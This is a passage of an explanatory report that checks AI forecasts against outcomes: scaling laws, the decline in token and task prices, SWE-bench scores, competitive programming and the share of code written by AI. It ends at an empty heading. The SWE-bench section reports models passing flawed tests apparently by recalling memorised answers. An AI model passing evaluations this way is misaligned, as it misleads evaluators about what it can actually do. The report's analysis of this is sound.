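The simpler of its two predictions was for *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. If p is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and if p is 0.8, it is about 0.22. The model's loss is the average over many tokens.

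Researchers had found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, or compute, for training. OpenAI fitted this formula to a series of smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants that the fit determines. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Rearranging the formula gives

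log(L − c) = log a + b log C

which is a straight line. OpenAI drew the line through the small models and extended it to GPT-4.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of smaller models, which used up to 10,000 times less compute. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results. GPT-4's final loss fell on the curve. OpenAI describes the prediction's accuracy as high but gives no percentage error.

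The other prediction was for HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. Here the *pass rate* is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI found that approximately

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α · C^(−k)

P is a set of problems, E_P is the average over that set, and α and k are positive constants. The left side shrinks as the model improves and reaches zero if every attempt succeeds.

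Suppose GPT-4's compute is C = 1, and take the invented constants α = 0.5 and k = 0.2. The formula then gives GPT-4 a typical pass rate of e^(−0.5), or about 61%. For a model with a thousandth of the compute, the right side is 0.5 × 1,000^0.2 ≈ 2, which gives a typical pass rate of about 14%. OpenAI instead estimated the constants from models with up to 1,000 times less compute, then used them to calculate the result for GPT-4.

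OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction of GPT-4's performance was very accurate. Predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI also acknowledged that a larger model sometimes does worse than a smaller one on an individual problem.

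This was a success, but outsiders can't check much of it. OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended but published them only with the results, so they were not public forecasts. The company also chose which group of problems to plot. It kept GPT-4's training compute secret, giving compute in its graphs only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and did not publish the constants, so nobody else can repeat the fit.

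GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, but the prediction was not for this headline score either. The score includes the 15 hardest problems and is an ordinary average, while the formula averages logarithms and so gives more weight to problems that a model rarely solves.

### Why loss does not predict a new ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small improvement could come from the model getting better at punctuation, French, organic chemistry or many other things. OpenAI's exam results show how uneven the gains from one model to the next can be.

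| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, out of 400 | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC, out of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AP Biology, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |
| AP English Literature, out of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest, out of 150 | 36 | 30 |
| Hard Leetcode programming problems, out of 45 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile of test-takers on the bar exam, up from about the 10th for GPT-3.5. It did not improve at all on the AP English Literature exam, and it did slightly worse in one mathematics contest. A single loss figure could not have predicted these differences between exams.

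Some abilities also appear suddenly even if the underlying skill grows smoothly. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and each step has the same independent chance of success. At 90% per step, the model completes the task 12% of the time. This rises to 36% at 95% per step and 82% at 99%. A forecaster who tracked only completed tasks would see little progress for a long time and then a jump.

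*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.30 and the others 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so it picks the right answer. A larger model gives the right answer 0.35 but one wrong answer 0.40, so it picks the wrong one. The larger model is better at predicting the correct text, yet its score is lower. To forecast the score, a researcher would have to predict how the probabilities of all the wrong options change, as well as that of the right one.

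Trends can even reverse. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model reads about a bet and its result, then judges whether taking the bet was a good decision. The right answer depends on the odds, not on whether the person won. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better. This was the same training run whose loss OpenAI had predicted accurately.

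The HumanEval formula avoids some of these problems by predicting pass rates directly, but it can't predict an ability that the smaller models lack entirely. It uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in the series could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

Amodei made the same distinction in 2023, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the basic scaling laws were fairly predictable but that the more detailed questions were "much harder to know". He also expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold. Predicting a date from a scaling law also requires a spending estimate like this, because the law relates loss to compute and does not predict when a company will be able to afford that compute.

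## Have AI prices fallen as fast as executives said?

Amodei's spending estimate was about training a model. The best-known claim about the price of using one comes from Altman, who wrote in February 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Estimates of the yearly fall that cover the period since then range from about 40% to 13-fold, largely because researchers measure different things.

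### Tokens, levels and tasks

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token and quote their prices per million tokens. The text a customer sends (input) usually costs less than the text the model writes (output). *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents analyse brain recordings, uses the standard formula:

cost = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000) × input price + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000) × output price

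In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A request with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 2.25 cents, with 0.75 cents for input and 1.5 cents for output. The newer GPT-5.5 cost twice as much.

The two models differ in ability, so this doesn't mean that AI was getting more expensive. To account for such differences, researchers pick a level of ability, such as a benchmark score of 65%, and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. That price can fall even if no company cuts the price of an existing model.

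Customers mostly want finished work, though, and its price also depends on how much text the model has to process:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task

Suppose the price falls from $10 to $5 per million tokens, but a new model uses 40,000 tokens for a job that used to take 10,000. The job now costs 20 cents instead of 10.

The price a company charges for a model also differs from what the company spends to run it. Providers rarely publish their costs, but outsiders can estimate parts of them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Better chips alone would therefore cut the cost of a given computation by about a third each year. Any larger fall in price must come from more efficient models and software, or from lower profit margins.

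Part of the fall in prices seems to have come from providers accepting lower margins. The venture-capital firm a16z said in 2024 that competition between providers hosting the same open models, such as Meta's, had lowered prices. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* finds that prices fell considerably more slowly for open models than for the market as a whole. Any company can offer an open model, so its price is probably closer to the cost of running it. Providers can't keep lowering prices by cutting margins once those margins are gone.

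### How much of Altman's claim was a forecast?

In *Three Observations*, an essay that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog on 9 February 2025, Altman wrote that the cost of using AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". His only evidence was a past drop of about 150-fold in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Taken alone, the claim describes a trend and is not a dated forecast. Altman also wrote that the effects on society would be significant "if these three observations continue to hold true".

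Altman seems to have extended the trend elsewhere in the essay, where he wrote that anyone in 2035 should be able to call on "the intellectual capacity equivalent to everyone in 2025". Ten years of tenfold falls would make AI 10 billion times cheaper, and the world has about 8 billion people, so the trend would give roughly that result. He showed no calculation and may have meant the sentence loosely. But the press also read his claim about prices as a prediction, as in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*.

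It is therefore reasonable to score the claim as a conditional forecast starting on the day he published it. On that reading, the price of a given level of AI should have fallen tenfold by February 2026 and about 32-fold (10^1.5) by August 2026.

Altman's example does not quite fit his claim of a 150-fold drop. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o at $7.50 at its release in May 2024, a fivefold drop. Altman probably had in mind GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released two months later at $0.26, or 144 times less than GPT-4. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4 on hard mathematics problems and in a ranking based on users' preferences, but it does not appear among the models that matched GPT-4's 86% on MMLU. So the price did fall about 150-fold for some uses, but for others the cheaper model was not as good.

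In July 2025 Altman went further, saying that OpenAI was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter" (Fortune, 2025). He gave neither a date nor a price, so the claim can't be scored. A year later, OpenAI still charged for its models by the token.

### The fall before the forecast

The most familiar price series starts with GPT-3.5, which scored 64.8% on MMLU and cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022. In October 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B scored 75% and cost $0.07, according to Epoch AI. Counting from November to October gives 23 months:

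total fall = 20 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 286-fold

fall per year = 286^(12/23) ≈ 19-fold

If the price had fallen tenfold a year, it would have dropped by 10^(23/12), or about 83-fold, in 23 months. The exact release dates are closer to 22 months apart, which raises the observed annual rate of decline to about 22-fold.

Much of this fall came from a single price cut in March 2023, a little over three months after the series begins, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2. Over the next 19 months, to October 2024, the price fell 29-fold, or about 8-fold a year, slightly less than tenfold. With the March 2023 cut included, the price fell by well over tenfold a year.

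Neither rate can confirm Altman's 2025 forecast, because the series ends four months before he wrote it. A fair test needs later prices. Altman could already see the prices in this series, and they may be part of the reason he chose a factor of ten. In 2024, a16z had already estimated that prices were falling tenfold a year and warned that the rate might slow.

Epoch AI's broader price study has the same problem, because the newest model in its list of cheapest models came out four days before Altman's essay. The study covers April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of 2025. Epoch tracked the cheapest model at various score levels on six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch was unsure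 whether they would last.

### Since February 2025

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the average cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set. Tenfold is at the top of the paper's range, and the paper was published nine months after Altman made his claim, so its results provide little evidence about the later period.

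The most favourable evidence for Altman comes from *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI by Emberson and Roodman (2026). For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, they calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date since 2023. They counted every token a model used, so they measured the price of an answer rather than of a token. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves 7.9% (0.53⁴) of the original price after a year, a 13-fold fall.

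One example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) falls almost entirely within the forecast period. Roodman and Bye report that on 31 January 2025 OpenAI released a model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, for an average of 30 cents a question. They call the model o3, though OpenAI's release that day was the smaller o3-mini. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the fall at about 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year. At Altman's rate, the price would have fallen 32-fold over the whole period.

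This example is a favorable one, because prices fall fastest when an ability is new. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of a score fell by about 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model had first reached it, but by only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later, possibly because the first company to offer an ability can charge a premium until its competitors catch up. The accuracy of Altman's forecast therefore depends on which "given level" he meant. A customer in 2025 who was happy with the level GPT-4 had reached in 2023 should have expected prices to fall about fivefold a year, not tenfold.

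The rate of decline also varied by type of task. A tenfold annual fall is about 44% a quarter. Costs fell faster than that on the mathematics benchmarks, by 50–52% a quarter, and slightly slower on the games, by 39–43%.

The 13-fold average also includes prices from before Altman's essay. If it covers roughly three years and the essay came about halfway through, the rate afterwards was below tenfold only if the rate before was above

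13² ÷ 10 ≈ 17-fold

That is possible, since several of the earlier estimates are higher. Emberson and Roodman's average therefore makes it likely that the forecast came true for benchmark scores, but does not prove it.

### Why one economist found a much smaller fall

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a much slower decline with a method that economists developed for computers, another product that keeps improving. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability. A regression then separates the effect of capability from the effect of time:

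log price = α + β × capability + δ

Here α is a constant, β is how much more customers pay for a more capable model in the same period, and δ varies by month. The change in δ is the price change for a model of constant capability.

Between January 2025 and July 2026 the average list price rose by 0.07 a year on this logarithmic scale. The models on sale also became more capable, which was worth a fall of 0.58 a year at the prices customers were paying for capability. The quality-adjusted change was therefore

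0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year

or a fall of about 40%, equivalent to 1.7-fold. A tenfold fall would be −2.3 on the same scale. With other ways of handling measurement error, and without six benchmarks that some models may have seen in training, Zhu's estimates range from 1.4- to 2.4-fold.

The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market, and prices did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu warns against using a rate from such a short period to forecast later prices.

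Zhu's index covers the whole market, but Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, which may be closer to what Altman meant. That price fell 1.6-fold a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3-fold a year for models above the 75th percentile. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports similar rates for token prices within market tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (1.9-fold a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (1.6-fold a year). Du's tiers do not hold ability constant, so customers got better models as well as lower prices.

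However, prices may have fallen much faster for the models people used most. In one of Zhu's checks, weighting 56 models on one marketplace in 2025 by usage gives a fall of about 22-fold a year, though the sample is small and the uncertainty runs from about 5- to 58-fold.

Zhu's main result and the 13-fold estimate can both be right, because Zhu measured the price of a token, while Emberson and Roodman measured the price of an answer. Epoch AI gave an example of the difference in February 2026. Scoring 27% on FrontierMath took about 43 million tokens in April 2025 but 5 million that December, or 8.6 times fewer. The cost fell only about threefold, so the average token must have cost almost three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, half Altman's rate.

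Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the result depends on the period. The price rose in the series that start in April and September 2025 and fell in the one that starts in March 2026, and the uncertainty range for each includes zero change. Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in mid-2026, and had to apply them to all earlier months. The counts cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data. Zhu reported a per-task result in the first version of the paper, in August 2026, and withdrew it in November.

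### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Many customers' bills have risen while the price of a given level of ability has fallen. One reason is that models now write far more text before answering. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI explained in his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that reasoning models become more accurate on many tasks when more money is spent on running them. A customer who wants the best available answer therefore has a reason to pay for the extra text. Gundlach and colleagues also found that running benchmarks with the newest models was becoming more expensive, even as the price of any given score fell.

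Agents, which work through a task in many steps, use even more tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) traces much of their cost to input, because the model has to read the same material again at each step. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record of its work. The record ends up 40,000 tokens long, but if the model reads all of it at every step, it processes

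2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens

Providers often charge less for text the model has recently read, but they still charge for it. The price of a task is also hard to predict. On the same coding problem, an agent's most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and using more tokens did not make success more likely.

Customers also give newer models longer jobs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this explains the sharp rise in the cost per task. It uses data from METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. On tasks of that length, the newest models cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. If so, customers pay more per task because each task involves more work, not because the same work has become more expensive.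 This is compatible with Altman's forecast, which was about the price of a fixed level of AI. He also wrote that lower prices lead to much more use.

### Was the forecast beaten, met or missed?

| What the price buys | Evidence | Fall per year | Verdict on tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token, adjusted for the model's ability | Zhu, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | Missed |
| The cheapest token above a fixed level of ability | Zhu, same period | 1.6- to 2.3-fold | Missed |
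| A fixed score, average of five benchmarks | Emberson and Roodman, since 2023 | 13-fold | Probably met |
| 75% on GPQA Diamond | Roodman and Bye, January 2025 to mid-2026 | about 80-fold | Beaten |
| 27% on FrontierMath | Epoch AI, April to December 2025 | about 5-fold | Missed |
| A completed task, adjusted for the model's ability | Zhu, from April 2025 | unclear | Unresolved |

The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score is the measure closest to Altman's wording, since he wrote about the cost "to use a given level of AI", and customers do pay less when they need fewer tokens for the same answer. By that measure, his forecast probably came true on average, though not for every benchmark, and not for abilities that were already old in 2025. Benchmark scores may exaggerate how much the cost of ordinary work has fallen, because companies can tune cheap models to do well on popular tests.

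But Altman illustrated his claim with the price per token, and by that measure he was far too optimistic. On Zhu's main estimate, the price per token at constant capability roughly halved in the 18 months from January 2025. At Altman's rate, it would have fallen about 32-fold.

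## Did the forecasts about coding and automated AI research hold?

Anyone can check Altman's price forecast, because AI companies publish their prices. Forecasts about coding are harder to check, because many concern work inside the companies. The table below lists four, ranging from a score on a public benchmark to a goal that OpenAI itself set, measured and declared met.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | What the forecaster expected | Due | Who measures the result |
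|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | November 2024 | About 90% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench | November 2025 | AI companies, but outsiders can rerun the tests |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2025 | "Maybe" first place in competitive programming | December 2025 | Contest organisers |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code, then perhaps nearly all of it | September 2025 and March 2026 | Each company, for its own code |
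| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI |

### Amodei's 90% on SWE-bench

In November 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Anthropic's newest model scored about 50% on SWE-bench, up from 3 or 4% for the best models at the start of the year. "I think in another year we'll probably be at 90%," he said (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He added that it "might even be less than that", presumably meaning less time, because about two hours later he guessed that models would reach at least 90% in another ten months. His forecast was therefore due in November 2025, or September 2025 by the shorter estimate.

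SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair real software, while HumanEval requires only short functions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature, that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and it has to change the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see:

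- tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it
- tests that passed both before and after, to make sure the change breaks nothing else

The model must pass every test to get credit for the task.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, included tasks with unfair tests or incomplete descriptions. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and in August 2024 published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. That set did not exist in January 2024, so Amodei's starting figure of 3% presumably came from the original version and his 50% from Verified. If so, part of the rise he described came from the switch to a fairer test.

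Amodei expected progress to follow an S-curve, since no score can exceed 100%. A simple way to extend such a curve is to convert each score p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and assume that the odds grow by the same factor every month. Between January and October 2024 the odds went from 0.031 to 1, a 32-fold rise in nine months. A score of 90% means odds of 9, so the trend would have reached it in

9 × log 9 ÷ log 32 ≈ 5.7 months

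or around April 2025. By allowing a year, Amodei gave models about twice as long as his own figures implied, but progress slowed even more than that.

On the due date, the best standard score was 77.2%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 reached 82.0% when it made several attempts at each task and submitted the most promising one. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 90%, and its system card (a company's report on a model's abilities and risks) is dated 7 April 2026. The model averaged 93.9% over five trials, according to *SWE-bench*, a reference page on the benchmark.

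timing error = April 2026 − November 2025 ≈ +0.4 years

The ten-month version was about 0.6 years too optimistic.

All these scores are self-reported, but outsiders can run the same tasks, as Epoch AI does. Scores also depend on the setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that results improved significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded the software that lets models edit files and run code, and allowed models more tokens. Amodei had not specified a setup, so any published result could have fulfilled his forecast, but none did by the due date.

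### What the faulty tests change

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, because flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

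Most of the flawed tasks had tests that only one particular way of writing the fix could pass. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked more than the task described. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the programmers had fixed at the same time.

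The audit gives a rough idea of how many tasks a good programmer could fairly be expected to solve:

flawed tasks = 0.594 × 138 ≈ 82

sound tasks = 500 − 82 = 418

The 362 tasks outside the audit may have flaws too, but o3 solved them consistently, so any flaws there did little to lower scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77.2% corresponds to 386 solved tasks. If all of these were sound, it solved 386 of the 418 sound tasks, or 92%, and Amodei's forecast came true on time for those tasks. But models sometimes pass flawed tasks too. OpenAI found that its later model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. If Sonnet 4.5 also solved 31 flawed tasks, it solved only 355 of the 418 sound ones, or 85%, and the forecast still missed.

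Models can pass flawed tests because they have seen the answers. The projects are public, and companies train models on public code. In one of the 31 tasks, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter appeared in a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark, with 15 rounds per task. All three reproduced some of the original repairs or task descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

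This also makes the first score above 90% hard to interpret. Mythos Preview solved about 469 tasks on average. Even if those included all 418 sound tasks, at least 51 were among the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. The model may have memorized or guessed the missing details, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

Flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, and nobody knows exactly how far the two effects cancel out. Amodei forecast the published score, so the forecast should count as a miss of about five months. Switching to a corrected score would repeat Hassabis's mistake with clinical trials, though with a better reason. But a five-month miss on a test with so many broken tasks is weak evidence of bad judgement.

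The programmers who maintain a project may also reject a repair that passes the tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review repairs by AI models, including GPT-5 and several versions of Claude, along with the original human repairs. The review covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR concluded that the maintainers would not have accepted many of the AI repairs that had passed the tests.

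OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then OpenAI audited that benchmark for flaws as well. The rise suggests that Amodei was right about the direction of coding ability, but two benchmarks have stopped being useful measures of it within months of each other.

According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the company could not leave the model alone to repair running systems because the model often mistook correlation for causation and stuck with its first explanation. In its reports on failures, it usually settled on one cause and overlooked the others. SWE-bench doesn't test this kind of work, since every task includes a written description of the problem.

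### Was an OpenAI model the best competitive programmer of 2025?

Competitive programmers solve short, difficult problems under a time limit, and the contest's computer checks their programs. OpenAI can't choose the problems or the checking system, so Altman's forecast can be tested more independently than most forecasts.

Altman made the forecast in Tokyo in February 2025. According to *We’re doing this new project called Stargate*, a forum post that transcribes some of his remarks, he said OpenAI's first reasoning model was around the millionth best competitive programmer in the world, a later one was in the top 10,000, and o3 was 175th. He said an internal model was already around 50th, and "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". 21CTO's *OpenAI’s Secret Internal Model Rivals Top Programmers*, which places the discussion at the University of Tokyo, made the much stronger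 claim that the model was "expected to become number 1".

His ranks came from Codeforces, a website that rates programmers over many contests, much as chess players are rated. By that standard, the forecast would be met only if a model held a higher rating than any human. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such a rating for any model in 2025, so the strict version of the forecast is unconfirmed.

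The main evidence for Altman's forecast comes from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading competition for university students. At the 2025 world finals in Baku in September, teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI announced that its system had solved all 12, while the best of the 139 human teams had solved 11. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. The ICPC ranks teams by problems solved and uses time and failed attempts only to break ties, so OpenAI's system would have finished first.

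OpenAI said that its system competed in an official AI track, where it received the problems in the same form as the students, had the same five hours, and had its programs judged by the contest's software in the same way. The company had not trained a model specifically for the contest. GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. Eleven problems were solved on the first submission, and the hardest took nine submissions.

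Other conditions favoured the machines. A human team has three members who share one computer, while OpenAI could run as many copies of its models as it wanted and did not say how many it used. "An OpenAI model" was also two models working together, though that would hardly make Altman's prediction wrong.

The bigger problem is that the ICPC is only for students, which excludes many of the world's strongest programmers. Older competitors did take part in the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitation-only championship in Japan. wes-roth reports in *OpenAI's Internal Model Almost Wins World Coding Competition* that an internal OpenAI system entered the ten-hour heuristic final on 16 July 2025 against 12 human finalists. It came second to a programmer known as Psyho. OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder ran the system in its standard testing environment.

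Another difference from the ICPC is that the heuristic final's problems have no known perfect answer, so contestants spend hours improving a solution, and the best score wins. A system could place first in one kind of contest and second in the other without any change in ability. In August OpenAI also reported a gold-level score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, where five of the 330 human contestants scored higher.

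OpenAI's systems finished second, sixth and first in three major contests within about two months. The forecast came true more than three months early if first place in one leading contest counts as "number one", but it remains unproven if the phrase means the best programmer in the world. Altman also committed himself to very little by saying "maybe", as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did by saying "plausible".

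### Who writes the code at Anthropic?

Amodei's forecast about the share of code written by AI is the best known of the four, and people often misquote it. In March 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, prefacing this with "I think we'll be there". He was less sure about the next step, saying that AI might be writing practically all code within a year (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The first statement is a forecast with a deadline of September 2025. The second, due in March 2026, only describes a possibility, so nearly any outcome is compatible with it.

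In the same answer he said that people would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure. He thought that as long as AI was bad at some of these tasks, it would make programmers more productive.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The forecast would be easiest to fulfil for Anthropic's own code, because the company makes a popular coding tool and can have all its engineers use it. A little over seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines of code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared code. Some teams had reached about 90%, but most had not.

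Redwood based its estimate partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it. But it fits Amodei's statements better than the headlines did. In September 2025 he gave a rough range of "70, 80, 90%" for the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether the model now wrote 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it did on many teams but "not uniformly".

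Anthropic later published a figure. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the share had really been 90% in October 2025, it would probably have fallen since then, which is hard to believe. The more likely reading is that Redwood was roughly right and that Anthropic as a whole had not reached 90% even by May 2026:

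timing error > May 2026 − September 2025 ≈ +0.7 years

Redwood had estimated that the 90% mark would take 9 to 15 months from the forecast instead of three to six, which meant some time between December 2025 and June 2026. To score Amodei's forecast, it read "three to six months" as a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. Redwood's author thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over 1 bit, the unit that Christiano used for his olympiad bet. That implies he would have put the chance of failure at slightly more than double Amodei's 35%, or a little over 70%. He made this comparison after the deadline, though, and did not claim to have written down a probability beforehand.

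Still, the share at Anthropic rose from a few per cent to about half in roughly eight months, so a forecast of little change would have been further off than Amodei's.

### Three ways to count a line of code

The shares that companies publish are hard to compare, because "written by AI" can mean several things. Suppose that in one week an engineer's team merges 1,000 lines, half of them written by AI. The AI also writes 4,000 lines of small scripts that somebody runs once and deletes. The share of merged code is

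500 ÷ 1,000 = 50%

but the share of all code is

4,500 ÷ 5,000 = 90%

Redwood thought that something like this was true at Anthropic. It put AI's share of the code closer to 90% than to 50% if throwaway scripts are counted, but said that few people have such scripts in mind when they hear that AI writes 90% of the code.

Google has used a third method. In *AI in Software Engineering at Google* (2024), the company counted characters that its engineers accepted from automatic suggestions:

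share = accepted characters ÷ (accepted characters + typed characters)

One measure of AI's share of Google's code came to about 50% in mid-2024, leaving out text that engineers had copied and pasted. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. He was evidently using a different measure, which he did not explain in detail, so the two figures don't show a decline. A forecast that AI would write half of Google's code by the end of 2024 could be judged right or wrong depending on the measure used.

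The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much more work gets done, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. If a team used to write 100 lines a day and now merges those 100 plus 900 lines of minor tools from AI, the AI's share is 90%, but the team's important work has not grown. Redwood guessed that a 90% share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive. One reader objected that good companies review what they merge, so the extra code must be worth something, and said a gain below fourfold would surprise him. Neither Redwood nor the reader had measurements from Anthropic.

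Companies can also raise the share on purpose. Redwood noted that engineers at an AI company may use its tools as much as possible to learn and to test the product, even where doing so saves no time.

### From one company to the industry

Amodei spoke of "the code" and of programming in general, and later in the same answer he extended the argument to every industry. A listener could reasonably have taken him to mean all professional programming, and on that reading the forecast missed by a wide margin.

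No one counts the whole industry's code, but Google is a useful upper guide, since it builds its own models and has strong reasons to use them. Fortune (2025) gave its share as more than 25% in March 2025, the month of Amodei's forecast. Pichai put it at well over 30% in April, and the company told investors early in 2026 that it was about half. To bring the average up to 90%, every line written at a company with a 50% share would need four lines from companies where AI wrote everything:

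(1 × 50% + 4 × 100%) ÷ 5 = 90%

Even Anthropic was not such a company. Banks, hospitals and government offices, which adopt new tools more slowly, would have lowered the average further.

At Meta's developer conference in April 2025, Zuckerberg guessed that AI would do maybe half of the company's development within about a year. His forecast covered only one company, predicted a much lower share than Amodei's, and allowed at least twice as much time. No company-wide count from Meta for spring 2026 has come to light, so the forecast can't be scored. AI's share of code reached about half at Google by early 2026 and probably at Anthropic by late 2025, so it plausibly did at Meta too. But "development" includes planning, testing and reviewing as well as writing code, so a count of lines would not settle whether the forecast held.

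Zuckerberg's earlier forecast is no easier to judge, because he gave no test for it. In January 2025 he told investors that 2025 would be the year of a software agent with the abilities of "around a good mid-level engineer", as Fortune reported, though he thought dramatic change might not come until 2026. A mid-level engineer fixes bugs, which SWE-bench measures, but also works out why a system has failed, which Mythos Preview still did badly in April 2026.

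### The automated research intern

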